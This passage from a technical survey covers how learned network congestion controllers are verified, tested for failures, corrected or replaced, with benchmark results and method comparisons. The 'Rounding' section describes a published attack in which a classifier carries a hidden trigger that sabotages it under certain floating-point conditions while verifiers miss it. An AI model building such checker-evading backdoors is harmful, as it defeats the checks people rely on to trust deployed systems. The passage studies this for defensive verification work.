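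This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. diffRL relied on two of them. Its results may still be right, because the benchmark uses classifiers, some of them with architectures that no network controller uses. Even if the 206 cases were a random sample of hard problems, a verifier that passed all of them could still be wrong on up to 1.4 percent of such problems, by the formula given earlier.

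Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection because, according to Kaulen and colleagues, all of its properties had counterexamples. In the 2026 version, five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. NeuralSAT also gave eight answers that the organisers penalised, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

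The table shows results for six tools on all 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track. The last column combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, which the published totals don't separate.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
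| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Vibecheck's clean record is notable for an AI-written tool. But the organisers usually don't know the true answer, so they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

SobolBox shows the weakness of this rule. It estimates outputs from samples, so it can't prove anything, yet it received credit for nine proofs on a benchmark of image generators, where no other tool received credit for more than eight. The ninth property may well be true, but the competition had no way to tell. The scoring can also reward guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses gains points on average if its claims of proof are marked correct more than 15 times out of 16.

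### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, while in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The order of operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a unit that computes such a sum. The result depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and it switches the network between normal and sabotaged behaviour. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 percent in 32-bit.

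Another version's behavior depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running the PyTorch library, it got almost everything wrong when it processed one image at a time but worked normally when it processed ten at a time, even though the network and the images were the same.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the sabotaged networks. Every configuration missed both the sabotage that depended on precision and the best-hidden version of the sabotage that depended on the order of addition. However, none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the order-dependent version. The verifiers had correctly analysed the function on real numbers, but the computer ran a different function.

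*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász and colleagues later proved that interval methods like Canopy's can fail whenever the order of addition is unknown. The bounds are reliable if the order is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the network.

Ordinary rounding is a much smaller threat when the controller is small and nobody has sabotaged it. When a computer adds *n* numbers in any order, the error is at most about (*n* − 1) × *u* × the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 256 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, that is about 0.0015. An engineer can calculate how these limits build up through the layers and require the property to hold by a margin larger than the total. The engineer would clearly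 see the danger in the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, for which the same formula gives a possible error of about 4.

Properties without a margin remain a problem. In whiRL's counterexample for heavy loss, Aurora outputs exactly 0, but the property requires a negative number. An output of −0.0001 would have satisfied the property, although it would change the sending rate by only 0.00025 percent. Different software could easily round the same output to either side of zero.

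The competition's earlier rules allowed counterexamples to violate the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses its target by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

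### From the checked model to the running code

The replaced activation functions in the Aurora studies are the most obvious mismatch between a checked model and the original. Others are easier to overlook. For example, Linux stores the congestion window as a whole number of packets, while Canopy's verifier works with real numbers. This makes no difference to the rule about long queues, because if the calculated window is at most 110 packets, the rounded one is too.

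Rounding is more likely to break the rule about noise. Suppose noise moves the calculated window from 30.4 to 30.6 packets, a change of 0.7 percent, which is within the permitted 1 percent. After rounding to the nearest packet, the window moves from 30 to 31, a change of 3.3 percent. Whenever the window is below 100 packets, a one-packet change breaks the rule, so the certificate covers a calculation that the kernel doesn't reproduce.

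A certificate also covers only the neural network's decisions, and Cubic keeps adjusting Canopy's window between them. For example, a certificate may establish that the network lowers the window from 110 packets to 108 when the queue is long. Cubic can then raise it to 113 before the next decision. The certificate is still correct, but the sender has enlarged its window despite the long queue.

To run a controller inside the kernel, where floating-point arithmetic is awkward, an engineer would probably compress the network by converting its weights to integers with fewer bits. The compressed network is a different function and needs its own proof. One advantage of integer addition is that it gives the same answer in any order, provided the numbers don't overflow. Szász and colleagues mention such arithmetic as a possible route to guarantees that hold for the running code.

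Bilal and colleagues measure part of this gap. Their system requests a service rate for each queue from a packet scheduler, which may deliver less. They record the ratio of delivered to requested service, take a low value such as the first percentile, subtract a margin, and use the result as the minimum share they assume the scheduler will deliver. About 1 percent of the recorded ratios lie below the first percentile by definition, so the margin has to cover them.

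The formula also sets a minimum for this share, so the system can request too little when the real share is lower. Suppose the minimum is 0.8 but the scheduler delivers only 0.6 of what the system requests. To remove 60 packets, the system requests 75 and gets 45. The action can still be marked "certified" even though the guarantee no longer applies. The paper states that the guarantee requires the assumed share to be valid, so the theorem is sound, but an operator may read only the status.

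### After retraining

Repeating the proof after every retraining or fine-tuning can take a lot of computing time. If each of the 210 robustness queries for one version of Zangooei and colleagues' wireless allocator ran for its full 600 seconds on a single machine, the check would take 35 hours, too long for a controller retrained daily.

A proof can allow for small changes if it treats the weights as ranges too. The tiny controller from the earlier example multiplies its second hidden unit by 1.1. Its largest window change is 1 minus that weight, so the rule about long queues holds for any weight of at least 1. A proof for all weights from 1.05 to 1.15 would still hold after modest rounding of that weight. Ladner and colleagues list NNV, a tool whose latest version can analyse changes in weights. But ordinary retraining may move the weights well outside any range a verifier can handle.

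A software update can change a network's behaviour even when the weights stay the same, just as changing the number of images per batch did in the earlier example. A useful certificate would therefore record the exact weights, the numerical format and the versions of the surrounding software, and an engineer would rerun the proof when any of them changed.

### Proofs that a second program can check

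So far, a certificate has meant a verifier's verdict that a property holds. Relying on that verdict means trusting the whole verifier, including its search methods and any external solver. Some verifiers can also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this ability to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

Their method uses Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.1. Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

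For the tiny controller, the proof contains the on and off cases from the exact search described earlier, along with the multipliers used to rule out growth in each case. If both hidden units are on, growth requires 0.9*d* > 1, but multiplying *d* ≤ 1 by 0.9 gives 0.9*d* ≤ 0.9. If the first unit is off, then 2*d* ≤ 1, but multiplying *d* ≥ 0.75 by 2 gives 2*d* ≥ 1.5. If the second unit is off, then *d* ≤ 0, which contradicts *d* ≥ 0.75.

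The checker checks the arithmetic in each case and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, even if the verifier's code has bugs. The drawback is that the proof of a hard property may need a very large number of cases.

The checker is a program, so it may contain errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that they could prove the checker correct. That proof does not establish that the requirement is right or that the verified controller matches the running code.

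Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only for the verifier it was built for, so it can't expose errors in most other tools. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer have since published more work on generating and checking such proofs. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually, but in 2026 they still accepted verdicts without them. The published results from whiRL, diffRL and Canopy also rest on verdicts without proofs.

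General proof assistants such as Lean also separate finding a proof from checking it. A small core program checks every step, so an AI system could write the proof and nobody would have to trust that system. People would still have to read the statement it proved. No AI-written Lean proof appears to have been published for Aurora, Orca or Pensieve. Vibecheck is the nearest example, but its AI tool wrote the verifier, so users have to trust the verifier's code. Bilal and colleagues describe machine-checked proofs of their own software as a natural next step.

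### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. The approach needs a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that the proof applies to the model, not the world, and that nobody can model people or biology accurately enough for the risks that matter most.

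Network controllers are a favourable case for the proposal because they are small and engineers can measure throughput and delay. Even here, researchers have chosen thresholds by hand, published conflicting proofs, and proved little about a neural controller and its network together. These problems support the critics' doubts about models and specifications. They are weaker evidence about whether proofs can scale, because the proposal doesn't require anyone to analyse a large neural network directly. An AI system could instead write a simple controller and its proof, much as CCmatic's search produced congestion-control algorithms that a verifier could handle.

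## What are the alternatives to proving a learned controller safe?

An engineer who can't get a useful certificate for a neural controller can search for the conditions in which it fails, correct its actions before they take effect, or replace the network with rules short enough to read. None of these requires a proof about the network itself.

### Searching for avoidable failures

A search that simply tried to lower throughput would cut the link's capacity to almost nothing, where every controller does badly. Hè and colleagues built ReGuard to look for high regret instead. Regret is the gap between what the controller achieves and what another controller could have achieved under the same conditions. For a sequence of network conditions *e*,

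regret(*e*) = reward of the best reference controller in *e* − reward of the tested controller in *e*.

On a link that is down, both rewards are low and the regret is close to zero.

Nobody can compute the best possible controller for every sequence, so ReGuard uses the best of several hand-written algorithms as its baseline. For Sage, these are BBR, Cubic and NewReno, a version of Reno. Sage and each of the three run in separate copies of the Mahimahi emulator, with link changes happening at the same moment in every copy. The reward weights throughput at 0.60, short round trips at 0.25 and avoiding loss at 0.15. A second program, also trained by reinforcement learning, picks the next link conditions and gets a higher reward when Sage's regret is higher. Users can limit the loss rate or how fast capacity changes to keep the conditions realistic.

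Comparing a learned controller with several reference controllers is better than using only one, because each reference has its own weaknesses. In Mazilu and colleagues' tests, BBRv3 collapsed when random loss exceeded 2 percent, so a comparison with BBRv3 alone could miss a learned controller's failure at those loss rates.

Earlier tools used parts of this approach. In 2019, Gilad and colleagues trained an adversary to push simulated video and congestion controllers away from a model of the best possible result. In 2022, CC-Fuzz used a genetic algorithm to vary both the link and the competing traffic, and found bugs in simulated versions of BBR and Cubic. That same year, Genet searched for conditions in which a learned controller did worse than a hand-written one, then used them for training. Chen and colleagues' adversaries, described earlier, targeted utilisation.

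Ahmed and colleagues designed AdvNet to maximise the gap between a controller and a reference before ReGuard did so, although Hè and colleagues list AdvNet among the tools that only minimise a controller's reward. ReGuard compares the controller with several references at once and uses the failures it finds to build a repair.

### How Sage fails

Sage fell 94 percent short of BBR in the earlier example because it treated intermittent losses on a fast link as congestion and backed off sharply. One of the main reasons for training controllers was to distinguish random loss from congestion.

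Sage's reward was on average 63.8 percent below the best reference in the conditions that ReGuard found, compared with 40.7 percent in randomly chosen conditions and 1.7 percent on ordinary traces. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, ReGuard found an average gap of 43.5 percent in completion time. In one test, Park sent 97 percent of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones were idle.

The paper's abstract gives a loss of 43 to 64 percent for three controllers, including Pensieve, but the detailed results for Pensieve report only a gap on a logarithmic scale. Pensieve also has a different reference, a program that knows the link's capacity for the next few pieces of video and tries every combination of bitrates. No real controller has this knowledge, so some of Pensieve's regret was unavoidable.

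Some of Pensieve's network conditions were too poor for streaming video at any quality. In the worst mismatch, the link carried 0.001 Mbps, and Pensieve chose the highest quality when the reference chose the lowest. A four-second piece of video would take 20 minutes to download at the lowest quality and almost five hours at the highest. The regret is very large, even though no viewer would wait for either download.

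Hè and colleagues also examined one of Sage's failures closely. When capacity fell from 150 to 5 Mbps, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11, then took over nine seconds to bring the window back to half its earlier size. BBR took 50 milliseconds. In the first second after the drop, BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets and Sage's averaged 19.

That comparison makes Sage look worse than it was. A 5 Mbps link takes more than 2.5 seconds to carry 1,097 packets, while a window of 19 is enough to fill it at round-trip times up to 46 milliseconds. The end of the longest slow period provides better evidence. After capacity returned to 150 Mbps, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

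The usual remedy, further training on the difficult conditions, recovered only part of Sage's lost throughput on the lossy link and made Sage worse on ordinary traces. The worst retraining method that Hè and colleagues tried increased Sage's gap on ordinary traces about 15-fold, which would bring it to roughly 25 percent. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble when they retrained Orca.

### Correcting Sage with learned rules

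ReGuard leaves the neural network as it is and adds rules that adjust its output:

1. In conditions with high regret, ReGuard compares Sage's actions with those of the best reference. It labels each of Sage's actions as too aggressive, too cautious or acceptable.
2. It describes the measurements at that moment by how unusual they are, for example whether the loss is in the top 5 percent of values seen on ordinary traces.
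3. A rule-learning program finds combinations of these descriptions that predict the label.
4. ReGuard searches for new failures in the corrected controller, adds them to the data and learns all the rules again from the beginning.

When a rule applies, it moves Sage's action up or down by a fixed step. Otherwise Sage's own action stands.

The first set of rules closed 80 percent of Sage's gap, 85 percent of Pensieve's and 79 percent of Park's. A new search against the corrected Sage still found an average gap of 15.3 percent. The next round of rules reduced this to 3.8 percent, and a third round hardly changed it. The rules also closed at least 90 percent of Sage's gap in conditions that ReGuard had not used for learning, which were found by Genet and by Gilad and colleagues' method. Sage also improved slightly on ordinary traces.

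One rule raises Sage's sending rate when loss has just jumped, the round-trip time is short and packets are arriving unusually slowly. This is right if the losses are random but wrong if a shallow buffer is overflowing. The same ambiguity affects Eliyahu and colleagues' requirement that Aurora do the opposite and lower its rate under heavy loss.

The rule may do little harm, since it applies only when Sage is already delivering very little and changes the rate by a limited step. The tests can't confirm this, because Hè and colleagues left fairness between several senders for future work.

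### What ReGuard's bound certifies

Hè and colleagues say that ReGuard certifies a lower bound on the controller's worst-case regret. If Sage does 64 percent worse than BBR under some conditions, its worst case must be at least that bad. A safety proof instead gives an upper bound, a stated limit that no failure can exceed.

The paper's main theorem does include such a limit:

worst possible regret ≤ regret found + ε + δ.

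The first error term, ε, is how far the search fell short of the highest regret it could have measured. The second, δ, is how far the reference controller used falls below the best one in the worst conditions. If the regret found were 64 points and each error were at most 5, we would have a safety guarantee that no permitted conditions could produce a regret above 74.

But Hè and colleagues assume these two limits hold without measuring either. They acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem doesn't prove that any particular search comes within ε of the maximum.

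ε is hard to measure because nobody knows the true maximum. Ahmed and colleagues' experiments suggest how large the error can be. They gave the same type of search about an hour to find bad conditions for BBR, using two ways of describing a network. With CC-Fuzz's description, a list of moments at which the link can send a packet, the search found at most a 14 percent shortfall in throughput. With a list of changing capacities and latencies, it found the 79 percent shortfall mentioned earlier. The first description gave the search more numbers to choose and didn't represent latency directly. Anyone who had used only that description would have thought BBR far more robust than it is.

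The meaning of δ depends on which reference controllers count. If only BBR, Cubic and NewReno count, ReGuard can run all three and pick the best, so δ is zero apart from measurement noise. The theorem then covers only failures that one of these three would have avoided. If every possible controller counts, nobody knows how large δ is. The paper's definition matches the first reading, but its remark that adding more algorithms would reduce δ matches the second.

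Noise can also affect the claim that a failure is at least as bad as the one found. The theorem concerns average reward over many runs, and emulated runs of the same conditions vary. A search that keeps the highest score from hundreds of conditions is likely to keep one that was partly luck. Ahmed and colleagues found that such winners scored significantly lower on average when retested. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time rerunning the 25 best candidates, repeatedly discarding the weaker half until only a few remain.

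### Correcting each action before it takes effect

Bilal and colleagues place a program called a certified operator between the controller and the equipment that forwards packets. At each short time step, the controller proposes how much of the link's capacity each queue should get and how much traffic to drop. The operator carries out the closest action that satisfies a set of limits. The safety guarantee applies to the action the operator carries out, so the controller can be a neural network, a language model or even a program designed to cause harm.

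The basic limit is a cap on the length of each queue:

current queue + most that can arrive − amount removed ≤ cap.

With 80 units queued, at most 30 arriving and a cap of 100, the operator must remove at least 10 units. If the operator drops nothing and the packet scheduler reliably delivers only 80 percent of the service requested, it must request at least 12.5 units, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10.

Suppose the link can serve 40 units per step, and the controller proposes 5 for this queue and 35 for another. The closest permitted action is 12.5 and 27.5, if 27.5 is enough for the other queue. If the controller had proposed 20 for each, the operator would have left it unchanged.

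When a queue exceeds a set threshold, a stricter rule requires the operator to remove more than can arrive. With a threshold of 70 and a margin of 2, the operator must remove 32 units instead of 10 from the queue of 80. At 80 percent delivery, it must request 40 units, the link's entire capacity.

Bilal and colleagues use this rule to prove a limit on the average queue length over a long period, but the limit is very loose. For this one queue, if the operator never removes more than 40 units per step, their formula gives a limit of about 2,300 units, which is much less useful than the cap of 100.

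The guarantee holds for a time step only if:

- the operator finds an action that satisfies every limit
- no more traffic arrives than the declared maximum
- the queue is no longer than the operator's estimate
- the scheduler delivers at least the assumed share of the requested service.

The operator can use old measurements by assuming the worst about what has happened since. For example, if the queue measured 60 units two steps ago, and in each step since then at most 30 units arrived and the scheduler removed 20, the queue now holds at most 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 units.

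The limit on arrivals is harder to guarantee. Some customers have contracts that cap their traffic, and equipment can enforce these caps. For other customers, Bilal and colleagues suggest taking a high percentile of recent arrivals and adding a margin. Without the margin, and with steps of one millisecond, traffic would exceed the 99.9th percentile about once a second if conditions stayed the same. The operator records each breach only after the traffic has arrived.

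When no action satisfies all the limits, the operator marks the step as infeasible, carries out a fallback action chosen by penalising any shortfall from the limits, and records the size of the shortfall. That step has no guarantee. If the operator may drop any amount of traffic, it can always keep a queue below its cap, but the senders then have packet loss instead of delay.

In simulations, a controller designed to starve some queues caused very long delays and reduced throughput. The operator shortened the delays and restored the throughput, although it could not certify every step. It changed little when controllers were well behaved. These tests used a simulator written in Python, so they don't show how closely a real Linux scheduler would follow the operator's requests. Bilal and colleagues have not formally verified the operator's code.

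Unlike a certificate for the neural network, the operator's guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so an engineer can retrain the controller every day without a new proof. But a cap on queue length would not have helped with Orca's low-window state, since a sender that sends too little keeps the queue short.

### Shielding

Bilal and colleagues compare their operator to shielding, an older method for controlling learned systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. In one, the shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, it checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

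A program decides which actions are safe by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) formally defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids every forbidden state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the system in safe states.

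A shield looks further ahead than the operator's cap on queue length. Suppose the link in the earlier example can serve only 25 units per step, the scheduler delivers everything requested, and nothing may be dropped. With 80 units queued, the operator can still certify a removal of 10. If 30 units then arrive, the queue reaches 100, and the next step requires a removal of 30, which is more than the link can serve. A shield would have found no safe state, because 30 units could arrive at every step and only 25 could leave. The operator's stricter rule for long queues would also have revealed the problem at 80 units, since it requires a removal of 32.

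Shields need a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates one with a single command and computes the shield once, before training starts. This works because its environments are small grid worlds with known rules, such as one with a slippery floor beside lava. For a congestion controller, CCAC's model of a path could perhaps serve as the environment model, but a shield that had to account for every behaviour the model allows might leave the controller few choices.

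### Replacing the network with short rules

An engineer can also use a neural network to discover a good policy, then discard the network. Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*, trained a network like Aurora and recorded its measurements and actions. A genetic algorithm then combined simple operations, such as arithmetic, comparisons and the slope of recent measurements, into formulas and kept those that best reproduced the recorded actions.

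The result is a small decision tree. If latency is steady and nearly every packet gets through, the sender speeds up. If latency starts to rise, it speeds up less. If latency keeps rising, it slows down and sets a flag to record that it is recovering from congestion. It clears the flag once conditions are stable again.

One tree did not suit every network, so Sharan and colleagues divided network conditions into four groups, trained a separate neural network for each group, and turned each neural network into a tree. A simple classifier chooses among the trees while the sender runs.

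| Controller | Time per decision, in microseconds | Throughput on a lossy 30 Mbps link, in Mbps | Squared error on a link with changing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 23 | 28.4 | 85 |
| Four trees | 37 | 28.6 | 44 |
| Aurora | 864 | 27.6 | 53 |
| BBR | Under 10 | 25.8 | 124 |
| Cubic | Under 10 | 1.3 | 126 |

The last column measures how far throughput was from the ideal as capacity alternated between 20 and 40 Mbps, so lower is better. A single tree followed these changes less well than Aurora, while the four trees did better. The paper gives the lossy link's loss rate as 1 percent in one place and 2 percent in another.

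Together, the four groups cover only about 7 percent of the combinations of capacity, latency and loss in the full ranges. Each group pairs a range of capacities with a range of latencies, and the faster links always have the shorter latencies, so a fast link with a long latency belongs to no group. The classifier still picks the closest group for conditions outside all four, but no tree's teacher trained on those conditions.

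Hè and colleagues object that a decision tree is least faithful to a neural network in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the tree to explain or verify the network. It matters less if the tree replaces the network, because then only the tree's own behaviour counts.

Sharan and colleagues offered no safety guarantee and did not test fairness. A short tree should still be easier to verify than a network, since a verifier could check each path through it separately. The recovery flag complicates these checks, because the same measurements can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. The genetic algorithm could also use sines and exponentials, which solvers for linear problems can't handle exactly.

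### Controllers written by language models

Language models can write such rules directly as code. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes one system that does this, PolicySmith. A person specifies what the program may read, what it must decide and how to score it. A language model writes candidates, a test program scores them, and the best ones become examples for the next round. The researchers, several of whom also worked on Canopy, argue that code is safer and easier to understand than a neural network.

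They tried the full process on web caching, where a program decides which stored files to delete. All eight of the resulting programs matched or beat 14 established algorithms on the trace used to develop them. Across all the traces in the same collection, each program beat every established algorithm on between 14 and 64 percent of the traces. The language model cost about $7 for all eight searches, which makes it practical to write a new program for each setting, but someone then has to notice when the setting changes.

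For congestion control, Dwivedula and colleagues tested only whether a language model could write code that runs in the Linux kernel. The kernel has its own verifier for small added programs, called eBPF programs. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed this check on the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. Common faults were decimal arithmetic, which the kernel doesn't allow, and missing checks for division by zero. These figures date from 2025 and are probably a poor guide to newer models.

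The kernel's verifier helps protect the computer from faulty code, but it doesn't check whether the code controls congestion well. On a 12 Mbps link, the candidates that passed the verifier used between 23 and 98 percent of the capacity, with average queuing delays from 2 to 40 milliseconds.

Other researchers give language models a smaller task or a different one:

- *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) asks for changes to BBR's existing code, because the models of that time struggled to write a whole algorithm.
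- *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (2026) aims to let people without specialist knowledge create their own algorithms.
- *CCA Reimagined* (2026) lets a language model set the congestion window itself, then asks GPT-5 to summarise its decisions as rules. According to the summary, the model enlarges the window only when there are no retransmissions, the round-trip time is stable and throughput isn't falling.

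Outside networking, *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that programs evolved by language models landed a simulated spacecraft about as well as neural networks did and were easier to understand.

Faults in a readable program are easier to repair, and a tool such as CCAC has less to analyse, but the program can still be incorrect, as BBR's stalls showed. CCmatic goes further by accepting a candidate program only when it comes with a proof.

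### How the alternatives compare with certificates

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Cost while the controller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for one decision | The verifier is sound, and the running controller is the one it checked | The property, for every input in the stated set | None |
| ReGuard's search | The emulator resembles the network, and the failure appears in repeated runs | A failure at least this bad exists | None |
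| ReGuard's rules | Failures in use resemble those the search found | Nothing, though the gaps shrank in tests | 0.6 to 0.9 milliseconds per decision for Sage |
| Certified operator | The limits on arrivals, queue length and service are correct, and so is the operator's code | Queues stay below their caps in certified steps, whatever the controller proposes | About 0.04 milliseconds per step for 128 queues, and 0.34 for 512 |
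| Shield | The model of the environment is correct | The system never enters a forbidden state of the model | A check of each action |
| Short rules or code | The test conditions resemble those in use | Nothing without a separate proof | 0.02 to 0.04 milliseconds per decision for the distilled trees, compared with 0.86 for Aurora |

The times come from different computers and programs, so they give only a rough comparison. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds and uses 41 percent of that time. ReGuard's rules increase this to between 48 and 50 percent. Bilal and colleagues call their timings preliminary because they did not record which processor they used.

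Certificates, the operator and shields all require someone to state in advance what must not happen. ReGuard needs only a reward and some reference algorithms, so it can find failures that nobody has thought to forbid, but only under conditions that its search can vary. In its usual setup for Sage, ReGuard varies only the link's capacity, so it would not find the failures that occur when a path gets longer. A fuller setup also varies delay and loss.

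An engineer who combines these methods must check what each guarantee still covers. Suppose a verifier has certified that Sage never enlarges its window when the queue is long. If the engineer then adds ReGuard's rules, one of them may raise the sending rate in that situation, and the certificate doesn't cover the corrected controller. A new proof must include the rules, which should be feasible because they are simple comparisons with fixed thresholds. The certified operator doesn't have this problem because it checks the final action after any other corrections.
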